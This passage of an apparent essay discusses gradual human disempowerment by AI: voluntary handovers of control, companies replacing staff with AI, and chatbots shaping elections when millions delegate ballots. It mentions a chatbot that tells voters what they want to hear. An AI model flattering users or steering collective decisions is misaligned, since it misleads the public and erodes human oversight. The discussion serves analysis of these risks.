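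A deliberate handover of control to AI may not be a loss. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. A country that voted to let AI set its interest rates would still be in control if it could vote to reverse the decision. If it couldn't, the vote would be its last act of control over them, and it would matter a great deal whether voters had gotten their view of AI from a chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear.

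The public statements are only weak evidence about what will happen, because executives can favor human control without giving anything up. They also mostly address a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Castro distinguishes between machines that govern people and machines that do more of people's work and decision-making. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Wang co-wrote, describes control slipping away through the second of these, as managers replace people with AI to avoid falling behind and nobody sets out to surrender authority. Companies can hand work to AI in this way without settling any question about free will. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

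It is hard to draw a line between doing tasks for people and governing them. One person who asks a chatbot to fill in a ballot saves an evening of reading. If forty million people ask the same chatbot, each only wanting help with a chore, the chatbot greatly influences who governs.
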